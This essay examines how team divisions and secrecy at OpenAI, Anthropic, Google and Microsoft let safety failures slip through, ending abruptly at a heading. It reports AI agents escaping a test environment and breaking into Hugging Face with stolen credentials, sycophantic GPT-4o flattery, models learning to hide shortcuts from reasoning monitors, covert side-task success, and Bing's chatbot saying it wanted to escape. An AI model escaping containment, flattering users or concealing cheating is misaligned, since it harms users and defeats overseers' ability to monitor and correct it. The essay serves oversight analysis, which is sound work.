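In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months before the escape, two employees had emailed top executives to warn that security was inadequate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that the executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

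Restricting what employees knew would not have contained those agents. The tests needed stronger isolation that people who understood the agents could inspect. In this case security and safety staff wanted much the same thing, and it conflicted with the release schedule.

OpenAI has since promised improvements. An article on the website of Congressman Ted Lieu's office reports that the company was introducing isolated testing environments and more monitoring for its more capable models. OpenAI also said that it monitored Astra for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training and evaluation. One of AsiaOne's sources said that in August the company reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a second round of this work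 with outside researchers and would more than quadruple its rewards for people who report critical flaws.

OpenAI could keep all of these promises without hiding a project from safety staff. But they are mostly statements of intent, and OpenAI had not said when the second round would begin. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He was describing competitive pressure, which could also lead a company to cut safety testing.

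### What safety researchers cannot test from outside

A safety researcher outside a tent can't run the model or examine its training data, and may not even know there is something new to study. Someone who hadn't heard that o1 wrote out long reasoning could not have asked whether that reasoning was honest. The safety report OpenAI published with the first version of o1 describes a search for deception in the model's reasoning traces, so some people inside the company did ask. Outsiders don't know when those people gained access, or how many of their colleagues would have tested something else if they had had access too.

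No public evidence shows how often tenting has delayed a safety test or caused a company to miss a danger. There is also no public evidence that any frontier developer gives its safety staff standing clearance, the right to learn about every project without asking the team that runs it. In 2024 OpenAI said that its leaders would brief the board's Safety and Security Committee on the safety tests of major new models, and that the committee could delay a release. But a briefing before a release may come late in a project, and the leaders still decide what the committee hears.

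Standing clearance doesn't have to add much to the risk of a leak. In the earlier example, adding 20 safety researchers to a tent of 50 people raises the yearly chance of a leak from 4.9% to 6.8%. Telling all 1,000 employees would raise it to 63%.

The security objection is that the same 20 people would be in every tent. A spy who recruited one of them, or an attacker who took over an account, would get secrets from the whole company, which tents are meant to prevent. Their clearance should therefore probably be limited. Safety staff could see every project's existence, purpose and test results, but get technical details only for the projects they are testing. They would also need a way to appeal if a team refused them access, because otherwise the team under review would control the review. A few people would still need more access to catch dangerous interactions between projects, and the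 company would have to accept the extra risk.

### Three dismissals over information handling

Unclear rules can discourage safety staff from sharing information even when they have access to it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety staff members, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

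Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny being the source of The Information's article and say they followed the company's norms as they then stood. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says the company told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes his reply: "Talking to METR was my job." The three also say that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation during it.

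Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Aschenbrenner gives a similar account of his own dismissal in 2024. OpenAI accused him of leaking, and he says he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers for comment after checking it for sensitive material.

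Wang, by contrast, had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. If this is accurate, a working need-to-know rule would have protected both her and the executive.

OpenAI has not published the specific reasons for the dismissals, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The three have an interest in their own version, and the company may have evidence that it can't release without exposing more secrets. But remaining employees can't tell what they are allowed to do. Google's staff had the same problem with its 2019 rule on need-to-know documents. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which it could do without revealing anything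 about its models.

They also asked OpenAI to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". How much those evaluators could see would depend on which employees' access they were given. If OpenAI's own safety researchers can see only the projects they have been cleared for, outsiders with the same access would be unable to see the rest.

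## Training mistakes that crossed team boundaries at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's tents and Google's handling of Dragonfly deliberately kept information from staff. Frontier developers have also made training mistakes that nobody was hiding from colleagues, in which work on one part of a model damaged another part or broke a rule meant to cover the whole model. The companies have mostly explained the technical causes, so whether divisions between teams were to blame is largely a matter of inference.

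A large developer's model combines the work of many groups. After the model has learned from a huge body of text, its developers train it further on examples of good answers, some written by people and some produced by earlier models. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a reward scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks come in environments, which are practice settings such as a simulated desktop or a set of maths problems, with code to score the attempts. One group may build an environment while another collects examples and a third designs a reward for a friendly tone, but all their work changes the same weights. A bad reward for one feature can therefore change how a model behaves everywhere, whereas GM's weak switch affected only the cars that contained it.

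### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry, and ChatGPT gave them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

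OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's flattery in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. This update combined changes to how the model used people's feedback, its memory of them and fresher data, among others. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more prone to flattery. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

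Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main reward marks a flattering answer down by 1 point, and three new changes each push its score up by 0.4. With one change the flattering answer still loses 0.6 points, and with any two it loses 0.2. With all three, its score is

−1 + (3 × 0.4) = +0.2,

and training starts to favour flattery. A reviewer who tested each change alone, or even every pair of changes, would have found nothing wrong.

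But OpenAI did test the combined model. It did well on automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured flattery, although it was discouraged by the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction, and later said that this "was the wrong call".

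OpenAI doesn't blame divisions between its teams. The gap between its research on emotional reliance and its launch tests suggests that such divisions contributed, but the final decision was an error of judgement by people who had heard the warning. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributes the problem to lapses in quality control, which could refer to either the divisions or the error of judgement.

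### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a single reward.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked to include them in a check of the model's verbal tics. The check showed that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The increase did not seem especially alarming, so the cause remained unknown until GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins even more often a few months later.

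A second analysis found that the goblins clustered in "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT's users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, that makes goblins about

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

times as frequent in Nerdy as elsewhere. The reward meant to encourage the personality tended to give higher scores to answers with creature words, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined.

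OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on. But as goblins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI also reuses some of its models' answers as training examples, which can reinforce a habit. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

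OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality but mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to limit the goblin mentions. A reviewer who had cleared GPT-5.5 because it lacked the Nerdy personality would have made a mistake like the FAA's with the 737 MAX, whose sensor went unreviewed because it was an old part.

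The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* treats the episode as a sign of a deeper problem in AI training. That seems fair, since a worse habit could spread the same way. Users noticed goblins because the word is so odd, but they would have had much more trouble noticing a slight tendency to agree with wrong answers.

OpenAI gives a technical cause, and a single team could have made the same mistake. But dividing the work would make such a mistake harder to find. Someone who tested only the Nerdy personality might well think a goblin fit the character, while someone who tested ordinary answers would have little reason to look at Nerdy's reward.

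### Rewards that could read the reasoning

A model's reasoning trace can reveal that it is cheating, for instance by rigging a test instead of fixing the program the test is meant to check. Developers therefore try to keep the reward from depending on the trace. If the reward penalises traces that mention cheating, the model can raise its score by cheating less or by cheating as before without mentioning it. After that kind of training, a trace with no mention of cheating is much weaker evidence of good behaviour.

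Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed in April that a "technical error" had given scoring code access to Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning traces in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The error was confined to office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and maths environments. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

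How much this mattered depends on what the scoring code did with the traces. They would not affect the score from a program that only checks whether a spreadsheet adds up. But in some cases the scorer was a preference model, an AI model trained to judge which answers are better, and it might well give a lower score to an answer whose reasoning revealed a trick. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

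Anthropic's tests gave mixed evidence. Mythos Preview solved maths problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was apparently not hiding useful information in its choice of words. In another test, the model had to carry out a side task without being noticed. It succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long traces, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets, but hasn't shown that it caused this increase.

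*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives detailed figures. Over the course of training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often it used words associated with them, fell by 61%. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward was computed without access to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall.

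Meanwhile, signs of shortcuts in the model's actual solutions increased by 26%. If those signs are a good guide, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number taken silently would have risen from about 11 to

126 × 0.364 ≈ 46.

Cheating had become more common, and silent cheating about four times as common. But someone who read only the traces would have seen far less talk of cheating and might have concluded that the penalty was working.

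These numbers don't apply directly to Mythos Preview. Google's run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Its penalty specifically targeted shortcuts, whereas some of Anthropic's scorers may have ignored the traces. The figures also don't show which of Google's teams were involved.

### A rule that perhaps nobody owned

The idea that Anthropic's error came from the way it divides its work comes from *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group that often works with frontier developers. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the reasoning trace.) Redwood, which says it is speculating "wildly", guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel, that each could independently make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for making sure none of them did.

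If the guess is right, Anthropic was like the imaginary company whose 30 teams each had a small chance of breaking a shared rule. The error appeared in three unrelated kinds of task, which is consistent with this. But the same pattern would appear if three groups had reused the same faulty code, in which case the problem was a shared component that nobody had checked.

Anthropic had made similar mistakes before. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of its training. With the earlier Claude Opus 4, the company seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid exposing the reasoning, so an owner would have had no settled rule to enforce. METR helped clear up the confusion.

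Redwood Research estimates that it would have taken a few person-hours to notice the larger error when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Building a process to catch such faults fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. The first figure is believable. If someone had inspected 100 random examples of what the scoring code received, and 8% of them contained a reasoning trace, the chance of finding at least one would have been

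1 − 0.92^100 ≈ 99.98%.

The same inspection would have had about a 1% chance of finding the smaller error, which affected at most one sample in 10,000. Redwood's estimate assumes the inspector would have known that the reasoning was not supposed to be there.

Redwood made its estimate from outside Anthropic, when it already knew which fault to look for. Anthropic has to guard against many faults at once, and a couple of person-weeks for each would be a lot of work in total. Redwood also concedes that Anthropic's case for the safety of its models did not rely much on the reasoning traces, and it doesn't regard these mistakes as typical of the company's safety work.

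In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, having heard that people there were working hard to do so. OpenAI then discovered that it had made the mistake too. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built a system to detect automatically when graders could read a model's reasoning, ran it over past training runs, and found that this had happened with several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had used the affected grader in 1.5% of episodes.

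OpenAI concluded that the damage was unlikely to be substantial. It found no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and its measure of how well people can monitor the model stayed fairly constant. Redwood, which saw a draft in advance, wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. It still worried that an effect too small for OpenAI to detect could matter over a very large training run. Although the mistake was public, outsiders would need to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done to judge that risk, and the company treats this information as commercially sensitive.

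### Eleven months without a filter

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, for almost a year, its safeguard against requests for help with biological weapons did not cover the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. This was a gap in a safeguard, not a training error, although developers use such ratings in training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's account in its second Risk Report. The safeguard consists of classifiers, programs that recognise and block such requests. Anthropic introduced them on its models in May 2025, but they did not run on any traffic from these platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged around 133 million messages with the models.

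Anthropic said the cause was a flag, intended only for internal use, that had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Without logs, nothing from these conversations reached the people who would normally review them, which partly explains why nobody noticed for eleven months. Another reason is that Anthropic had not considered the platforms a source of risk when it wrote its first Risk Report, in February 2026. It has since corrected that report's estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". An inventory of every route by which people could reach a model, with an owner for each, might have prompted someone to ask whether the filter covered this one.

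To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen exercise conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

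This is only partly reassuring. Anthropic admits that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a role in these exercises would have been enough. Such a person's requests would have looked like part of the job. Staff read only 30 of the 378 exercise conversations. If five of the 378 had been real attempts, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two-thirds of the time.

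Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". There is already some evidence for this. The company had Claude Mythos 5 review the report with access to internal documents, and the review turned up repeated failures in a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training. Some evaluations had leaked into the training data, which can make a model look better behaved than it is. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the same report, describes a test in which the AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review its old tests.

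Still, these disclosures don't show that Anthropic makes more mistakes than its rivals. thezvi thought slightly better of the company afterward, having expected mistakes at least as bad but fewer disclosures.

### Owners, automated checks and tests of the whole model

If nobody was responsible for keeping reasoning traces away from rewards, the obvious remedy is to make someone responsible. The safety leads in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment with AI agents offer some support for this. At a frontier developer, the person responsible could keep an environment out of training until its builders had shown that the scoring code could not read the trace. Someone else could be responsible for making sure that every route to a model passes through the filter.

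OpenAI's experience is a warning against relying on this alone. Staff there were reportedly working hard to keep the reasoning out of the rewards, but an automated scan still found places where it had got in. An owner who relies on each group's reports can miss such problems, as can a safety reviewer who relies on a form.

Automated checks don't depend on an environment's builders knowing or remembering the rule. Redwood Research suggests taking a finished attempt, changing only the reasoning, and running the scoring code again. If the score changes, the code is reading the reasoning. This test could miss a grader that reacts only rarely, so it would be safer to check whether the code receives the reasoning at all. For the bioweapons filter, checking the logs would have been useless because the flag had switched them off. Anthropic could instead have sent a test request through every route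 to see whether the filter blocked it.

An automated check finds only the faults that someone has thought to define. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked its environments for rewards that a model could exploit and for instructions that conflicted with the scoring. It fixed numerous problems but missed the exposed reasoning.

An owner or a check on each environment probably wouldn't have prevented GPT-4o's flattery, since no single change seems to have broken a rule. Someone had to test the combined model. Testing every combination of changes isn't practical, because ten changes have 1,024 possible combinations. A developer could instead test the full set and then leave out one change at a time, which takes 11 versions. This would have worked in the invented example about flattery, because removing any of the three changes makes the flattering answer lose again. But it would be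 expensive for a large model, since each version needs its own training run.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The method may eventually make bad habits easier to trace. OpenAI needed such a method for the goblins, whose source it found only after it had begun training the next model.

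Tests of the whole model are weakest where the reasoning has been exposed. If a test counts how often a model admits to cheating, a model that has learned not to admit it will get a better result, as it would have in Google's run. Developers may also lack the right test. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for it did not exist yet. For this rule, checking the scoring code before training is better than examining the model afterwards.

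Someone must also be able to act on the result of a good test. Some testers thought the April GPT-4o update felt off, but OpenAI had no rule for blocking a launch over such concerns. After withdrawing the update, it added tests for flattery and promised to block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and users liked the model.

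## Microsoft's central AI review and two cases outside its view

A company can put a central office in charge of rules that cross team boundaries. Microsoft has had one, the Office of Responsible AI, since 2019. Two cases, a chatbot test in India and the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud, show the limits of what that office and a safety board Microsoft shared with OpenAI could see.

### How a project reaches the centre

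Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the company's current review process. Before releasing a generative AI product or feature, a team answers a few factual questions about it. Software then assigns the release a risk level and a set of requirements. Nearly 2,500 cases went through this process between July 2025 and June 2026.

Microsoft gives sensitive uses of AI a closer look. It calls a use sensitive if it could foreseeably affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Teams must notify the Office of Responsible AI of any such use, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a filing on its AI practices. The office has handled more than 1,900 of these cases since 2019, including over 450 in the latest year. It handled roughly 240 a year over the previous six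 years or so, so the latest caseload was nearly double the earlier average.

The office relies on "champions", employees in the product groups who help their colleagues apply the company's rules. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, which may describe an older structure, describes the champion and the office advising the project team together, while senior leaders decide novel, high-impact cases. Today a council of corporate vice-presidents from across the business meets every quarter to oversee the programme. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council, and a board committee receives regular updates on the work. In 2024 Microsoft counted more than 400 people working on responsible AI, over half of them full-time.

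Central review can catch dangerous combinations that separate reviews would miss. Copilot Cowork, released in 2026, is an agent that can read a user's documents, manage a calendar and send emails with attachments. Reviewers recognised that a stranger might hide instructions in material the agent reads, as with the email assistant imagined earlier. Cowork now has to ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. But the reviewers had an advantage because one team had submitted all of these abilities in one product.

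The office probably doesn't examine most products in technical detail. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, carried out just over 100 operations in 2025. Even if each had covered a different product, they would have reached about one in 25 of a year's generative AI cases. The other reviews have to rely on automated tests and the product teams' own tests and records.

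The review also depends on the team's first answers. Microsoft recently added quality checks on how it sorts projects, which should catch some mistakes but not unfiled projects. The 450 sensitive cases include only those that reached the office, so the count doesn't measure how many should have. Placing champions in product groups is a good idea because they may hear about unfiled projects informally, but they may also find it awkward to report a colleague.

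The latest revision of Microsoft's rulebook added a separate chapter on AI applications from other firms. Teams that deploy them must now assess the risks and record the intended use and known limitations in an internal registry. This, too, works only if the team makes the entry.

### A chatbot test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed the most capable models. In a 2023 account of its safety policies, Microsoft said the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them for GPT-4. A model that crossed certain capability thresholds needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment".

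Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, according to a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI's governance division in April 2024, said that June that he had been told Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that it then did nothing to stop a wider release.

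Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, disputed this. He told the newspaper that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had approved it. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's safety record in general terms.

Two other accounts cast doubt on Shaw's denial. A book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, based on insiders' accounts, also describes a test of GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, gave a similar account in court, as reported in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told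 him, and all three accounts may go back to the same few people. Still, Campbell's account seems to carry more weight than Shaw's denial, because she was testifying at a trial and Shaw was answering a reporter.

Some of the confusion may come from Microsoft having run more than one test. According to Semafor, the company said in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. A 2022 complaint from an Indian user therefore doesn't show which model the user was talking to. A dated record of which model each test used would settle the question.

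In February 2023, Bing's chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the same chatbot months earlier, so the reports from India could have been a useful warning.

A team might honestly believe that a small test in one country is not a "release" and so doesn't need a review. But people were already using the chatbot. Microsoft has good reason to run small tests, because they expose fewer people to a fault. It gave Copilot Cowork to early users in March 2026, about three months before its general release. Requiring a review before anyone outside the company uses a product would still allow such tests, and teams would no longer have to argue about what counts as a release.

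The joint board was especially important because most Microsoft staff had to judge a product without being able to inspect the model inside it. In 2023 Lokmat Times relayed a Wall Street Journal report that only a few Microsoft teams had access to the code and weights of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's staff knew the model but might not know where Microsoft was testing it. The board was supposed to combine the two companies' knowledge, but it could do so only if Microsoft told it about the test.

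### What OpenAI's directors were not told

OpenAI's board of directors oversaw the whole company and was separate from the safety board. According to Hagey's book, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

The directors also got wrong information. In winter 2022 Altman told them that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One of them, Helen Toner, later learned that the board had approved only one. This was arguably worse than telling the directors nothing, because directors who believe a review has taken place have little reason to ask for one.

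Some OpenAI directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from public sources. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2024). She repeated this in testimony in May 2026 and added that she was used to the board not being informed, according to the Daily Journal. Tasha McCauley, another former director, also testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch. Shivon Zilis, a third former director, said that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication with it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

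The "board" in these accounts must mean the directors who did not work at OpenAI and whose job was to oversee the people who did, since Altman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, were also directors. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, so its managers may not have thought the launch needed the directors' attention. That is a reasonable explanation for not telling them about ChatGPT, but it doesn't explain the two missing approvals.

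None of these witnesses, who testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, was neutral. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the dispute was about OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle what the directors knew.

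Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a similar problem among the executives. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, and that his statement was untrue. Murati and the directors both relied on Altman's word for what others had decided. They could have checked it themselves if the safety board had sent them its written decisions directly.

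### Unit 8200 and the May 2025 review

The second case concerns a customer, Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, which used Microsoft's cloud computing service, Azure. By early 2025 journalists had reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's technology heavily in the war in Gaza, and a group of employees called No Azure for Apartheid was demanding that the company end its contracts.

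Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to help. They interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. On 15 May 2025 Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. But it acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices.

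Less than three months later, on 6 August, the Guardian published an investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call. They reported that Unit 8200 had used Azure since 2022 to store vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence sources told them that officers had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets. The unit's commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021. Microsoft said that Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store.

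Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September Smith announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including details of the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft turned off some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry but kept its other contracts with the ministry, including cybersecurity work.

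According to Smith, the investigators used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. They did not read any of the unit's data. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

Privacy therefore explains only part of what the first review missed. Microsoft could not listen to the recordings, but it evidently had records that pointed to the storage. Its investigators may have passed over a large storage contract in May because they were looking more narrowly for evidence that Azure had helped to harm people in Gaza. Anyone who had read the Guardian's report would have known what to look for, just as the Dragonfly leak had guided Google's employees.

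### What staff in Israel knew

Another possible reason is that some interviewees did not tell the investigators everything. The Guardian reported that Microsoft engineers had worked with Unit 8200 to build a separate, secured area within Azure. In August it reported that senior executives feared some staff in Israel had concealed what they knew from the first review.

If so, part of Microsoft knew much more than its headquarters did. But an executive's worry doesn't prove concealment, and the engineers may not have known what the recordings were for. An engineer can secure a storage system without knowing what is in it, and a military intelligence agency would have had good reason not to explain. Google's "Classified Team" for Project Nimbus is a formal version of this problem.

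The protesters at headquarters had suspected a problem before either review found one. Their campaign resembled those at Google, and participants faced similarly serious consequences. Two employees lost their jobs after interrupting Microsoft's 50th anniversary celebration in April 2025. In August protesters occupied part of the campus and then Smith's office, and Microsoft dismissed at least four people, citing serious breaches of its policies. It is hard to tell how much the protests contributed to the withdrawal of services. They kept pressure on the company, but the new evidence came from the journalists' documents and sources.

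Microsoft says in its 2026 transparency report that it has since updated its whistleblower policy and process, partly to deal with concerns about AI, so that employees feel more confident reporting them. This could help an engineer who discovers what a customer is doing, but one who sympathises with the customer's aims is unlikely to use the process.

### Trials, local offices and customers

The Office of Responsible AI can see much of what Microsoft builds, if teams declare it. It can also see some of what customers do. Nearly 30% of the latest year's sensitive cases, or about 135, were systems that Microsoft staff had built for particular customers. But the office may never learn of a customer that rents storage and runs its own software on it. A storage contract doesn't look like an AI product, even if the customer later uses AI to search the stored data.

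Microsoft replies that its customers own their data. This is a strong argument, because hospitals and newspapers also use Azure, and they would be right to leave a supplier that read their files to check on them. The second review showed that Microsoft could learn something important without reading customers' files. It always knows who its customer is, roughly how much the customer stores, where the data sits and which AI services the customer pays for. When an intelligence agency asks for its own secured area and a very large amount of storage, Microsoft could automatically send the request to a reviewer outside the local sales and engineering staff.

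That would produce some false alarms, and it would not reveal what was in the files. Customers can also leave. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft can end its own involvement in surveillance, but the surveillance may continue without it.

Microsoft can check what happens after release in products it runs itself, without relying on what teams declare. Outside researchers found that attackers could use its Copilot assistant to open files without leaving a trace in the usual audit log. Microsoft had a second set of logs that captured the activity, a backup that Anthropic lacked for its bioweapons filter. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries and found no sign that anyone had exploited the fault.

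A second record would also have helped with the India test. To run the chatbot, Microsoft had to put a particular model on its servers and send users' questions to it. If the servers had blocked outside users' questions from reaching any model without a recorded approval, the team would have had to ask the safety board or deliberately bypass the block to start the test.

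## Official lists of AI systems: the United States government's inventories

Microsoft's central office depends on teams to declare their projects. In the US government, the law requires most agencies to list their uses of AI every year and publish whatever isn't sensitive. The government is the largest organisation to have published an AI inventory and had it audited, and the audits show how hard it is to compile a complete one.

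### From an executive order to a law

President Trump signed *Executive Order 13960* in December 2020. It required agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI, share the lists with one another and make them public. Agencies also had to check whether the AI they already used met principles such as accuracy and safety, and fix or retire any that did not. The order did not cover national security systems, research, or AI inside common commercial products such as word processors.

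Congress wrote the inventory into law two years later. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies on the president's behalf, sets the detailed rules. In March 2024, under President Biden, it told agencies to identify uses that could affect people's rights or safety and to report how they were managing the risks, according to a summary by the law firm Mintz, *OMB Issues Guidance to Federal Agencies on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). By 1 December, agencies had to stop any such use that lacked the required safeguards, unless they had an extension or a waiver. *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, from the CIO Council, the government's council of technology chiefs, counts 227 such uses in mid-December and 206 extensions.

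After Trump returned to office, OMB's director, Russell Vought, replaced these rules with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which keeps the annual inventory and makes each agency's chief AI officer responsible for maintaining it. The new rules also merge the rights and safety labels into one, "high-impact", for AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety.

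### Why the totals mislead

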